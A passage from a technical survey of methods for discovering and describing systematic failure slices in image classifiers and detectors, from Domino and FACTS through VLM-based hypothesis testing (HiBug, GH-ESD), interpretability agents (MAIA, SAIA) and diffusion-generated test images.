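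The best grouping algorithm also depended on the type of slice. With CLIP vectors, Domino's mixture model scored 0.64 on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, about twice the score of the next-best algorithm. On correlated slices, a much simpler method did best. It sorted the cases into the cells of the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of correct label and system answer. This makes sense for the necktie detector, because its false alarms are mostly people with glasses, so the false-alarm cell nearly matches the planted slice. Correlated slices make up 57% of the benchmark and include the chest-drain problem, so an auditor should look at the confusion matrix before trying a more complex method.

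The EEG settings show that the approach can work without images. The team trained an encoder on 6,254 recordings paired with neurologists' reports and used it to look for planted weaknesses in simulated seizure detectors. Average Precision@10 was 0.70 with this encoder, compared with 0.53 with vectors from an existing seizure classifier, though with only 30 settings the 95% confidence intervals just overlap. The encoder also outperformed those vectors on trained detectors. In three examples where the detector did worse on young patients, Domino chose reports that mentioned a young age.

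In the naming step on photographs, Domino ranked thousands of phrases and put the true name or a synonym first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlated slices and 39.0% of noisy-label slices. The name was among the top ten for 49% to 57% of slices, depending on the type. An auditor who reads only the first phrase will therefore usually read a wrong one, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can create "a false sense of security".

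### A direction instead of a cluster

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) look for a single direction in the embedding along which cases get harder, which is simpler than looking for clusters that can lie anywhere. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate the CLIP vectors of correctly and wrongly classified images with a flat boundary. The direction w, perpendicular to this boundary, points from the errors towards the successes.

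Captions receive a score on the same scale. If r is the vector of a general caption such as "a photo of a person" and c is the vector of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", the score is

w · (c − r) / |c − r|

The subtraction isolates the added detail, and the caption with the most negative score describes the hardest cases. The SVM's accuracy on images it was not trained on measures how consistent the errors are. In tests with planted weaknesses, this accuracy rose with the strength of the weakness.

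One test used a classifier of old and young faces, trained mostly on old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the SVM flagged as likely errors. In another test, Jain and colleagues made one of five subclasses rare in each of 20 classes, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The rare subclass had the most negative caption in 80% of the classes, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. However, the method had only five captions to choose from, whereas Domino had thousands.

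On X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the method led the researchers to a pattern in how patients had been positioned. The audited classifier detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Among patients without effusion, 38% of all images, 55% of the errors and 60% of the flagged images were anteroposterior views, which hospitals can take of patients too ill to stand. The SVM added little, since counting positions among the errors would have shown almost the same thing. The researchers found the pattern without the help of a caption, by noticing that the flagged images were blurrier and darker and then checking the recorded position.

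A method that finds a single direction per class can miss failures when the class has more than one failing subgroup. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, 2024) describes a classifier of aquatic mammals that did badly on both beavers (34%) and whales (37%). One end of the direction represented dolphins and otters, which the classifier handled well, but the other end represented neither beavers nor whales.

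### Exaggerating the shortcut before grouping

A classifier that relies only slightly on a shortcut makes few errors because of it, and these are hard to group. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by increasing reliance on the shortcut. It first trains a classifier with a strong penalty on large weights, so that the classifier learns the simplest rule available, such as "grass means bird". It then fits a mixture model in this classifier's feature space.

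In that example, *FACTS* returned separate slices for birds in water and birds at sunset, which it named using frequent words in machine-written captions. It also returned a slice of birds in grass, which the auditor can discard because the classifier got all of them right. Yenamandra and colleagues report improving Precision@10 by up to 35 points over earlier work.

The drawback is that an auditor needs the training data and must train a new classifier. *ladder* (2024) objects that such a heavy penalty departs from standard training. A slice found in the exaggerated classifier is therefore only a hypothesis about the original, but the auditor can test it by running the original on the same cases.

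An independent comparison partly supports *FACTS*. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reran it on photographs of six kinds of thing in six settings. In the training images, each kind appeared mostly in one setting, such as mammals among rocks. They compared *FACTS* with their own simpler method, which splits each class's images by the classifier's confidence and clusters each half. The table gives each method's Precision@10, in percent, when it learned its groups from similarly skewed images and then sorted a balanced set. The columns show the strength of the planted link between kind and setting.

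| Method | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 29.7 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Domino | 26.0 | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| *FACTS* | 53.3 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| Simple clustering | 51.3 | 46.8 | 41.9 |

Domino did worse than random groups. When it learned from balanced images instead, it scored between 44% and 53%, so it seems to need more examples of the unusual combinations than a skewed dataset contains. *FACTS* did best in every column, but on skewed test images with a 75% link it scored 31%, compared with 52% for simple clustering. Csurka and colleagues could not reproduce the original paper's scores from its published code.

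*FACTS* may cope with strong links between classes and backgrounds because the classifier's full list of probabilities reveals the background. For example, a classifier that has seen mammals mostly among rocks gives a plant among rocks a high probability of being a mammal. This works because every background in the test is linked to some class, which an auditor cannot count on elsewhere.

### Words before groups

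Domino and similar methods assume that pictures with something in common lie close together in the embedding. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) tested this on celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. Two portraits that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than two random portraits 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if shared attributes had no effect on distance. A cluster will therefore usually include pictures that do not fit its description. *ladder* likewise describes the slices from Domino and *FACTS* as often inconsistent in meaning.

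Two methods avoid the problem by turning each picture into words before they look for a pattern. Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduce in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, runs a captioning model on the misclassified images of a class and extracts the common keywords. Many of these will simply name the class, so it gives each keyword a a score:

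s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's CLIP vector and the vectors of the wrongly or correctly classified images. For a classifier that tended to miss waterbirds on land, "bird" scored −0.09 and "bamboo" 2.85 (the scale appears to be cosine similarity times 100). Across the keywords for waterbirds, the score correlated at −0.95 with a measure of the classifier's accuracy on images that matched the keyword.

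The keywords do not have to come from a prepared list. In photographs of household objects from around the world, the keyword "cave" appeared for wardrobes that a classifier had missed, because wardrobes in poorer homes often stood in dark rooms. In ImageNet, "flower" appeared for ants mistaken for bees. The classifier in the ant example was CLIP, which was also used to evaluate the keywords. Concepts that CLIP represents badly could therefore go unnoticed.

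Kim and colleagues compared five captioning models. All five produced "man" for misclassified blond people, "forest" for misclassified waterbirds and "beach" for misclassified landbirds, but only one produced "rainforest" or "lake". Finding the obvious failures therefore depends little on the choice of captioner, while finding the finer ones depends on it more. Like CLIP, captioning models may work poorly on medical and satellite images.

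Kim and colleagues also used the keywords to sort the training images into groups, then trained new classifiers to do well on the worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 48% to 90% for hair colour and from 63% to 91% for waterbirds, about as high as with hand-labelled groups.

A single keyword can miss a failure that depends on several things at once. *PRIME* uses a tagging model to list what is in every image, whether the classifier got it right or wrong, and then tries combinations of up to four tags. A combination counts as a failure mode if it meets three conditions, here with the values used for a set of 17 animal classes:

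- At least 30 images have all the tags.
- Accuracy on them is at least 30 points below the average for the class.
- Removing any tag raises accuracy noticeably, by 10 points for a pair of tags and by less for larger sets.

The last condition keeps irrelevant tags out of the description. For example, on these 88,400 images, the classifier recognised 86% of apes but only 42% of black apes hanging from a branch. On new images, it recognised 41% of apes with all three tags, about 55% with any two and about 70% with any one.

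The search took under five minutes and returned 132 failure modes. With about 100 tags per class, there are some four million combinations, so a few might fall below the threshold by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on unseen images, where 86% of the failure modes still showed a drop of at least 25 points. But there are fewer than 132 distinct weaknesses. The list for cats, for example, includes both "tiger + walk" and "bengal tiger + walk", which have the same accuracy (28.57%) and are probably the same pictures.

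Because *PRIME* relies on words, it cannot find a pattern that the tagger has no tag for. *ViG-Bias* (2024) instead keeps the clusters but changes what goes into them. It uses maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier's answer to direct attention to those regions. This improved the results of Domino, *FACTS* and Bias-to-Text on three datasets.

### Scoring the descriptions

A description can fit a group of errors perfectly without saying why the system fails. Csurka and colleagues separate these two qualities. They start from a fixed list of sentences and find, for each one, all the images it describes. A sentence names a real weakness if the system's average performance on those images is below its overall average by more than a set margin. The measures are then:

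- the share of images in a group that a chosen sentence describes;
- the share of the chosen sentences that name a real weakness;
- the share of all the real weaknesses on the list that the method found;
- the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct choices divided by the number of sentences that are either chosen or correct.

If the list contains ten real weaknesses and a method returns eight sentences, four of them correct, it has found 40% of the weaknesses. Its Jaccard index is 4/14, or 29%.

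Csurka and colleagues applied these measures to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network was trained on images of European cities in clear daylight, and one test used driving images from India. One method chose the sentences closest to each group of hard images. Its descriptions held for 72% of the images, but only 2% of the chosen sentences named a real weakness. A second method removed any sentence that also fitted the nearest group of easy images, which raised the share of sentences naming a real weakness to 38% but lowered the share of images described to 28%.

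Contrasting can also discard a correct description. In a test with bad weather and darkness, the closest sentences included "taken at night", which described a real weakness. The contrasting methods dropped it because the nearest easy groups also contained night scenes. Domino's subtraction has the same risk whenever the cause of failure is common throughout the class.

Subtraction can also cause the opposite mistake, which is to choose a phrase that differs from the class in the right way but does not describe the slice. In the car example, "a photo of a cave" with the vector (0, 5) would score far below both "car" and "interior" before subtraction, but after subtraction it would score 10 and beat "interior". One method that Csurka and colleagues tested guards against this by considering only sentences already close to the group.

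The scores depend on how sentences are matched to images. Where no labels existed, a sentence counted as a match only if two vision-language models both classified it as describing the image. Compared with human labels, this test was right 83% of the time overall but found only 38% of the true matches. Small differences between methods on the street scenes are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

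All the methods in this comparison choose from a list of sentences that someone wrote beforehand. The auditor does not have to guess which sentence is true, but the list has to include it. Csurka and colleagues used one list that only named objects, such as "an image showing a tunnel". It contained just five real weaknesses and had no sentence for pictures taken at night.

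## Generating hypotheses with language models and checking them case by case

A language model can write the candidate descriptions, so nobody has to prepare them. AdaVision used GPT-3 to suggest descriptions, but a user chose among them and marked the pictures. Newer methods use a vision-language model (VLM) for the marking. It receives each case with a description and outputs whether the two match. The program then compares these outputs with the audited system's errors.

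### Tags and their combinations

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) looks for failures by tagging every picture. It asks ChatGPT a question about the task, such as which attributes describe human appearance, and gets attributes like age, gender and hair colour. BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, finds possible values for each attribute in a sample of pictures, then assigns every picture one value per attribute. Each tag or combination of tags, such as young women with brown hair, defines a slice of the data, and HiBug reports the slices with low accuracy.

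Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on planted correlations from Domino's benchmark. It found the right attribute in 84.9% of 457 settings and the exact property in 72.6%. Both rates are much higher than Domino's 41%, but HiBug had an easier task because its test left out every setting with a correlation below 0.7.

Most of HiBug's attributes describe the main object. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) adds attributes of the background, such as clutter, and of the whole image, such as sharpness. GPT proposes some of them by comparing pairs of pictures from the dataset, and others when asked what makes the task hard.

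More attributes mean many more combinations. With n attributes and at most m tags for each, the number of slices that combine k tags is at most

C(n, k) · mᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes from n. Twenty attributes with four tags each give 80 single tags, 3,040 pairs and 72,960 triples.

HiBug2 avoids checking most tag combinations because adding a tag can never make a slice larger. If fewer than ten pictures show a white van, the program skips every longer combination that contains "white" and "van". It can't use accuracy to skip combinations in this way, because adding a tag can raise or lower accuracy. For combinations of four tags, the search ran about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

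The faster search still returns too many slices for a person to review. HiBug2 reported 1,086 failing slices for a small model that classifies five kinds of bear and 4,808 for the widely used object detector YOLOv8 on street scenes. A slice counted as failing if the model's performance on it was more than 20 points below its average. Some slices will meet this criterion by chance, because a classifier with 78% accuracy gets five or fewer of ten random pictures right about 5% of the time.

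The long lists are more useful for comparing models. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four detectors, but by only 31% among three classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detectors fail on objects that are hard for any detector, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data.

This may explain why a language model can guess some failures without any information about the audited system. Chen and colleagues gave GPT only the attributes and tags and asked it to predict failing slices. Performance on the predicted slices was 18% below average for both image classification and object detection, and 27% below for locating people's joints.

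Some failures do not fit into tags. A detector may report a truck where there is a dumpster that looks like one. The tags "dumpster", "large" and "metal" describe the object but not its resemblance to a truck, and adding the tag "truck" would select pictures that contain both a dumpster and a truck. Similarly, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" fit both a bicycle partly hidden by a person and a person partly hidden by a bicycle. Someone could add an attribute called "looks like a truck", but only after thinking of that failure.

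### Whole sentences as hypotheses

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each hypothesis as a sentence. The same Apple team described an earlier version in *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Like Domino, GH-ESD needs a labelled test set.

The hypotheses come from two sources, one of which is general knowledge. The program sends a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short description of the task and asks for every reason a vision model might fail at it. The reply contains phrases that can be searched directly, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and broader attributes to explore, such as what hides the bicycle.

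The other source of hypotheses is the data. A VLM captions a sample of image regions, focusing on one of the broader attributes. The language model then collects the values that recur in the captions, such as "by a person" and "by a car", removes duplicates, and rewrites the values as hypotheses such as "bicycle obscured by a person".

The matcher is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM small enough to run on one GPU. For each object that the detector found, missed or wrongly reported, the program sends the matcher the picture, the coordinates of a box around the object and the hypothesis, and asks for a yes or a no. It doesn't use the answer itself. Before a VLM produces a word, it gives every possible word a raw score called a logit, and GH-ESD turns the logits for "yes" and "no" into a matching score:

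c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If a dumpster gets a logit of 14 for "yes" and 12 for "no", its score is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. Another dumpster with logits of 12.5 and 12 scores 0.62. The VLM would answer "yes" for both, but sorting by score puts the clearer match first.

The choice of score strongly affects average precision. In a test on part of the team's benchmark, average precision was 0.47 with the yes/no logits, 0.23 when the VLM wrote its confidence as a number, and 0.18 when it could also answer "not sure".

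Marking each face with a box also helps. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten top-ranked cases belonged to the true slice when the program pointed to each face, compared with six when it judged whole pictures. A picture of a crowd may contain one partially hidden face that the detector missed and a dozen clear ones that it found.

### Do errors rise with the score?

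The audited system's error rate in a slice depends on the minimum matching score for including a case. GH-ESD avoids choosing one cut-off by testing whether errors become more common as the score rises. It discards objects that score 0.5 or less, sorts the rest by score and slides a window along the list. In every window with at least five objects, it fits a straight line to the errors against the scores. GH-ESD keeps the hypothesis if the steepest of these lines has a slope above 0.2. At a slope of 0.2, the error rate would rise by 10 percentage points as the score went from 0.5 to 1.

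"Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed the test. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend. "Cars occluded severely by trees" matched too few objects to be tested. In the earlier version, the program rejected "bicycle at night", an idea that many auditors would have believed, because the error rate for bicycles fell as the pictures matched that description better.

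However, an error rate can rise without being high. Suppose a detector misses 20% of all bicycles, and its miss rate rises from 5% to 15% as pictures better match "bicycle against a plain wall". The hypothesis can pass even though these bicycles are easier than average to detect. If the detector instead misses 60% of a slice however well the pictures match the description, there is no trend, and the hypothesis can fail.

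Using only the steepest line also raises the risk of picking up a trend that arose by chance. For example, five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94 produce a slope of 20 if the only error is on the highest-scoring object. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which guards better against chance trends and performed about equally well. Their trend test's F1 score was on average only 3.7% higher than that of a plain cut-off on the error rate, so an auditor loses little by reporting the error rate as well.

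### The GESD benchmark

To test the method, the team built a benchmark called GESD. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on more than 12,000 pictures of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three senior researchers studied the pooled errors and wrote 42 hypotheses, 21 each for detection and segmentation. Examples include a detector missing closed umbrellas or reporting strollers as bicycles. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors fit each hypothesis and correcting the boxes and outlines.

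The table gives Precision@5, Precision@10 and Precision@20, each averaged over the detection slices. FACTS and HiBug were designed for whole images, so the team had to adapt them.

| Cases counted | FACTS | HiBug | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Top 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Top 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

*SliceLens* reported a lead of 0.42 in Precision@10 over HiBug, then the strongest competitor in the comparison. Adding HiBug2 cut the lead to 0.10. With Gemini as its language model, HiBug2 scored 0.77 on the top five cases, almost level with GH-ESD.

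The difference is larger for an auditor who has to read the results, because HiBug2 produced about 36 times as many descriptions as GH-ESD and still missed more of the known failures. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses. About 74% of them matched one of the experts' slices, and together they covered 19 of the 21 slices (90%). HiBug2 produced 3,666 tags and combinations, of which 36% matched an expert slice, and together they covered 71% of the slices.

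Most of GH-ESD's success on this benchmark came from the language model's general knowledge. Precision@10 was 0.62 with only the hypotheses that the model wrote from the task description, 0.21 with only those drawn from the captions, and 0.73 with both. The two sets shared only 14% of their patterns, so the captions added failures that the language model had not suggested. The benchmark's images show common objects, such as umbrellas, suitcases and cars, that appear often in a language model's training text. General knowledge might contribute less for an unusual sensor or a factory part.

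### How the benchmark favours its own method

GESD contains no errors outside the experts' slices, because the team replaced every other model mistake with the correct answer. This gives the benchmark a clear set of correct answers, but real test sets contain many unexplained errors. If a detector also misses cars in fog and the experts did not list fog, GESD records those cars as correct detections. A search that proposes fog then finds no failure and gets no credit, even though the hypothesis is correct. Removing the other errors also means that they cannot lead a search away from the experts' slices.

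With so few errors left, a wrong description can get a high score. In one segmentation slice, the models drew the outlines of partly hidden airplanes too wide. GH-ESD's best match was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", with a Precision@10 of 0.9. For people missed inside cars, the best match was "out of focus person", also at 0.9. The airplane description probably scored well because few other airplane errors remained, so almost any description of airplanes would lead to the right cases. An auditor who trusted it would collect pictures of painted airplanes, which might not fix the error.

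The comparison of 102 hypotheses with 3,666 tag slices has a different weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and also judged whether each description matched an expert slice, so it may have favoured its own phrasing over HiBug2's strings of tags. The experts' slices are also written as sentences, many about context or resemblance, which suits a method that produces sentences. In HiBug2's favour, the team applied a loose standard to its tags. The gap is wide enough that it would probably remain with a different judge, but its exact size is uncertain.

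### Results on older benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also compared GH-ESD with earlier methods on three image classification benchmarks: Waterbirds, hair colour in the CelebA celebrity portraits, and NICO++, which contains six categories in six settings. The table gives Precision@10. The percentages for NICO++ show how strongly the training images linked each category to one setting.

| Method | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% | Waterbirds | CelebA |
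|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FACTS with ViG-Bias | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FACTS | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| LADDER | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Domino | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Directions (Jain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Bias-to-Text with ViG-Bias | – | – | – | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Bias-to-Text | – | – | – | 0.92 | 0.64 |

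Zhang and colleagues copied the older methods' scores from the original papers, except for LADDER on NICO++, which they ran themselves. The rows therefore do not all come from the same classifiers, and a difference of a few hundredths means little. Csurka and colleagues failed to reproduce the published FACTS scores, which is another reason for caution.

GH-ESD's task descriptions also gave the language model hints for its hypotheses. The description for NICO++ listed all six settings, including grass, rock and water, and the one for Waterbirds mentioned that the birds had been cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds. An auditor of an unfamiliar system cannot provide such hints.

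These hints may explain why the choice of language model hardly mattered. On NICO++ at 95%, Precision@10 was 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of matcher mattered more (see the next table). Of the three matchers, SigLIP is a CLIP-type model that compares vectors, while the other two answer questions.

| Matcher | Precision@10 | Time per 1,000 images |
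|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.51 | 0.1 seconds, plus computing the vectors |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 5 minutes |

Judging with a VLM is slower than comparing vectors but noticeably better, and a small local model does nearly as well as a large commercial one.

The team also tried to use one of its findings to repair a detector. They retrained it on pictures of bicycles and gave more weight to the kinds of object it was doing worst on, treating pictures with a bicycle partly hidden by a person as separate groups. Its mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining on bicycle pictures. However, the weighted version also used a learning rate five times as high, so the hypothesis may not account for all of the improvement.

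### Searching without labels

GH-ESD needs a test set with correct answers, which someone who downloads a classifier may not have. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) starts with only the classifier and a description of its task. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, lists attributes that might affect each class, with their possible values, and writes a caption for every combination. The program then retrieves 20 pictures per caption, either by using CLIP to search 12 million captioned web images or by searching Bing.

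The caption serves as the label. If the program searched for "a minibus at night", it counts every result as a minibus at night. The bias score for a value is the classifier's accuracy on its pictures minus the average accuracy for the attribute's other values:

φ = A(value) − average of A(other values)

If the classifier recognises 90% of minibuses by day, 75% at dusk and 60% at night, the score for night is its accuracy at night minus the average of the other two, or 0.60 − 0.825 = −0.225. In a real run, the method reported that a standard ImageNet network was worse at recognising minibuses at night, and that another was worse at recognising spherical birdhouses than rectangular ones.

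Retrieval errors can look like classifier errors. If the search for minibuses at night returns some ordinary buses, the classifier correctly labels them as buses, but the program counts those answers as failures. The unusual combinations an auditor most wants to test are also the hardest to retrieve. When Guimard and colleagues used CLIP to find combinations of attributes in celebrity portraits, little more than 40% of even the top-ranked pictures were correct.

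Their main test compared the reported biases with those measured from labels. The table shows what share of the measured biases each method found with the right direction, found with the wrong direction, or missed. Bias-to-Text, unlike Classifier-to-Bias, had access to the labels. The ImageNet-X rows are for a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Test | Method | Right direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
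| CelebA | Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| CelebA | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-X | Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-X | Classifier-to-Bias, web images | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

Classifier-to-Bias found more, but on ImageNet-X it was wrong as often as right about whether the classifier did better or worse on images with a given feature, such as partly hidden objects. Its high share of misses is partly due to the scoring, which required reported and labelled biases to match closely in wording. The scoring does less to explain the wrong directions. The method can produce a list of possible biases to check when no labels exist, but someone still has to look at the images before trusting any of them.

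Work on unknown biases has continued in 2026, with more emphasis on repairing them. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) detects these biases and then edits images to create examples that go against them.

### Agents that run their own experiments

The methods above use hypotheses written in advance and test each one once. A human investigator would use the result of one test to choose the next. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, which works this way. MAIA is an agent, a model that can call other programs, and runs on the VLM GPT-4V. A user might ask it in which contexts a classifier fails to recognise labradors. MAIA then writes short Python programs that find the pictures the classifier responds to most strongly, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and record how the classifier reacts. After each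 result, it revises its hypothesis or designs another test.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA mainly on single neurons inside vision networks. MAIA described what made a neuron respond, and the researchers checked whether pictures made from the description produced a strong response. Its descriptions were often about as good as those of human experts with the same tools. It still needed supervision because it tended to look for evidence that supported its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from a few pictures. To reduce the first problem, MAIA can have the results described by a separate copy of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments.

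Researchers still use the design. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a compact version on local VLMs to name visual concepts and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. Its instructions recommend only one to three generated or edited images per experiment, so small samples remain a concern.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a successor to MAIA that tests its conclusions before reporting them. For example, SAIA might first conclude that a classifier recognises teddy bears best in educational settings. A separate language model then writes prompts for pictures of teddy bears in and out of such settings, and an image generator makes the pictures. If the classifier's scores for the two sets differ too little, SAIA looks for the reason and starts again. Here, the highest scores went to pictures of children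 playing with the bear, so that became the next hypothesis. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial systems with planted weaknesses, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from the beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the systems' scores better than MAIA's did. They also predicted the scores better than the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, so revising an answer helped more than repeating the search. But when GPT-4 compared descriptions with the true weakness, it chose SAIA's over those of the other methods only 59% to 62% of the time for strong weaknesses, where 50% would mean it chose both equally often.

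SAIA did worse when the planted weakness went against common associations, as in a glasses detector that favours young wearers. Li and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model's learned associations limit which hypotheses SAIA tests. An agent of this kind is therefore most likely to miss failures that would also surprise its user.

On existing systems, SAIA found that YOLOv8 gave pedestrians higher scores near crosswalks, and that CLIP's image encoder recognised scientists best in traditional laboratories. Both findings are differences in scores, and a pedestrian with a lower score may still be detected. An auditor would have to count the pedestrians YOLOv8 misses away from crosswalks to know whether it fails there.

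Systems with two weaknesses were harder still. Li and colleagues built five that gave full scores only when two conditions held together, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both conditions in four of the five. In five other systems, either condition was enough for a full score, and SAIA found both in only one. MAIA did not find both conditions in any of the ten systems. Li and colleagues think that SAIA stops once it has one explanation that works. If so, an auditor would have to ask it to keep searching after its first success.

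## Creating test images from written descriptions

MAIA and SAIA make some of their own test pictures, which lets them test cases that nobody has photographed. Even LAION-5B apparently has no picture of a primate with a broom, but an auditor with an image generator can create one from a written description.

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the text prompt, until a picture remains. An auditor can use one to make a new picture or to change one described property in a real photograph. A new picture can show almost anything, but the generator fills in every detail the prompt leaves out. An edited photograph keeps most of its details, so the auditor can compare the system's answers before and after the edit.

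### Generating, describing and generating again

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, start with only the name of a class. Their search has five steps:

1. Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, makes pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and an ImageNet classifier labels them.
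2. The program groups the misclassified pictures by the label they received and by appearance.
3. Flamingo, a captioning model, describes each group in a few short sentences.
4. Imagen makes new pictures from the description, and the program compares their failure rate with that of the plain prompt.
5. The program tries each sentence separately and drops adjectives, to find a shorter description that works as well.

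Domino stops once it has a description, but the fourth step here tests whether the description predicts new failures. The table shows the results of the program adding a phrase to the plain prompt for three classes.

| Class and added phrase | All failures | Confused with | Rate of that confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
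| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% |

The classifier was about 500 times as likely to call a fly a bee when the prompt mentioned a flower. The team needed 1.4 million pictures from the plain prompt to get 20 such errors, but only 2,800 from the prompt with the flower. The changes are small in percentage points. The net, which had the largest effect, raised the overall failure rate by 5.4 points, well below the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* reports failure rates orders of magnitude higher for the groups that AdaVision's users found among real photographs.

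The failure rates were low partly because the generated pictures were easy to classify. On real ImageNet photographs, the same classifier failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen tends to draw typical examples. The failure rate on generated pictures is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on real ones, even when comparing the rates for two prompts is informative.

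The generator's biases also limit what the search can find. When the researchers wrote their own prompt for Persian cats walking in snow, the classifier failed on 8.15% of the images, a much higher rate than with the green background. The search had missed this failure, probably because Imagen rarely draws a cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it. Other rare things appear too often in the generated images. For example, about 9% of the crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature.

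### Listing the combinations in advance

An auditor who knows which conditions matter can name them in the prompt. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared general and specific Stable Diffusion prompts, using 100 combinations of car colour, car type and background. With the prompt "an image of a car", at least one combination appeared in fewer than one picture in 10,000. When the prompts named each combination in turn, all of them appeared regularly.

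The PromptAttack method fills in a template with values for several attributes. For minivans, the attributes were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. PromptAttack tested only 1,230 of them, chosen so that every possible combination of three values appeared at least once.

A smaller example shows how this saves work. Suppose a car can be small or large, red or blue, and in snow or sun. That makes eight combinations, but four are enough to include every pair of values:

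- small, red, snow
- small, blue, sun
- large, red, sun
- large, blue, snow

PromptAttack can miss a failure that depends on a particular set of four or five values, because it skips some combinations.

PromptAttack generates 16 pictures per combination and ranks the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in the correct class. The median limits the influence of a few badly drawn pictures. But if most of the pictures for a combination don't show a minivan, the method reports a failure even though the classifier may be right.

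The search found that several classifiers mislabelled pictures of small orange minivans, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, as snowplows. One of them, ViT-B/16, made this error on 300 of 1,000 such pictures, although changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan picture did not cause it. Metzen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that snowplows are often orange and often appear in snow, and a rear view hides the plow. In a separate search on pictures of people, a classifier labelled up to 25% of the pictures in some groups, such as old African men with long hair, as "ape".

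Metzen and colleagues also used the classifiers to check the pictures. VGG16, an older network, misclassified 25% of the orange minivans as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for 1%. Since ConvNeXt-B recognised minivans in nearly all of the pictures, VGG16's errors are unlikely to be due to bad pictures. Wiles and colleagues collected generated pictures that one network had misclassified, and found that a separately trained network of the same design also misclassified 78% of them. Such agreement is harder to interpret, because the two networks may share a weakness, or some of the pictures may not show what the prompt asked for.

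### Matching the original dataset

A generator can depict an object differently from how it appears in the audited system's training data. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and found that an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the results. An auditor could easily have mistaken this mismatch for a severe problem with grass.

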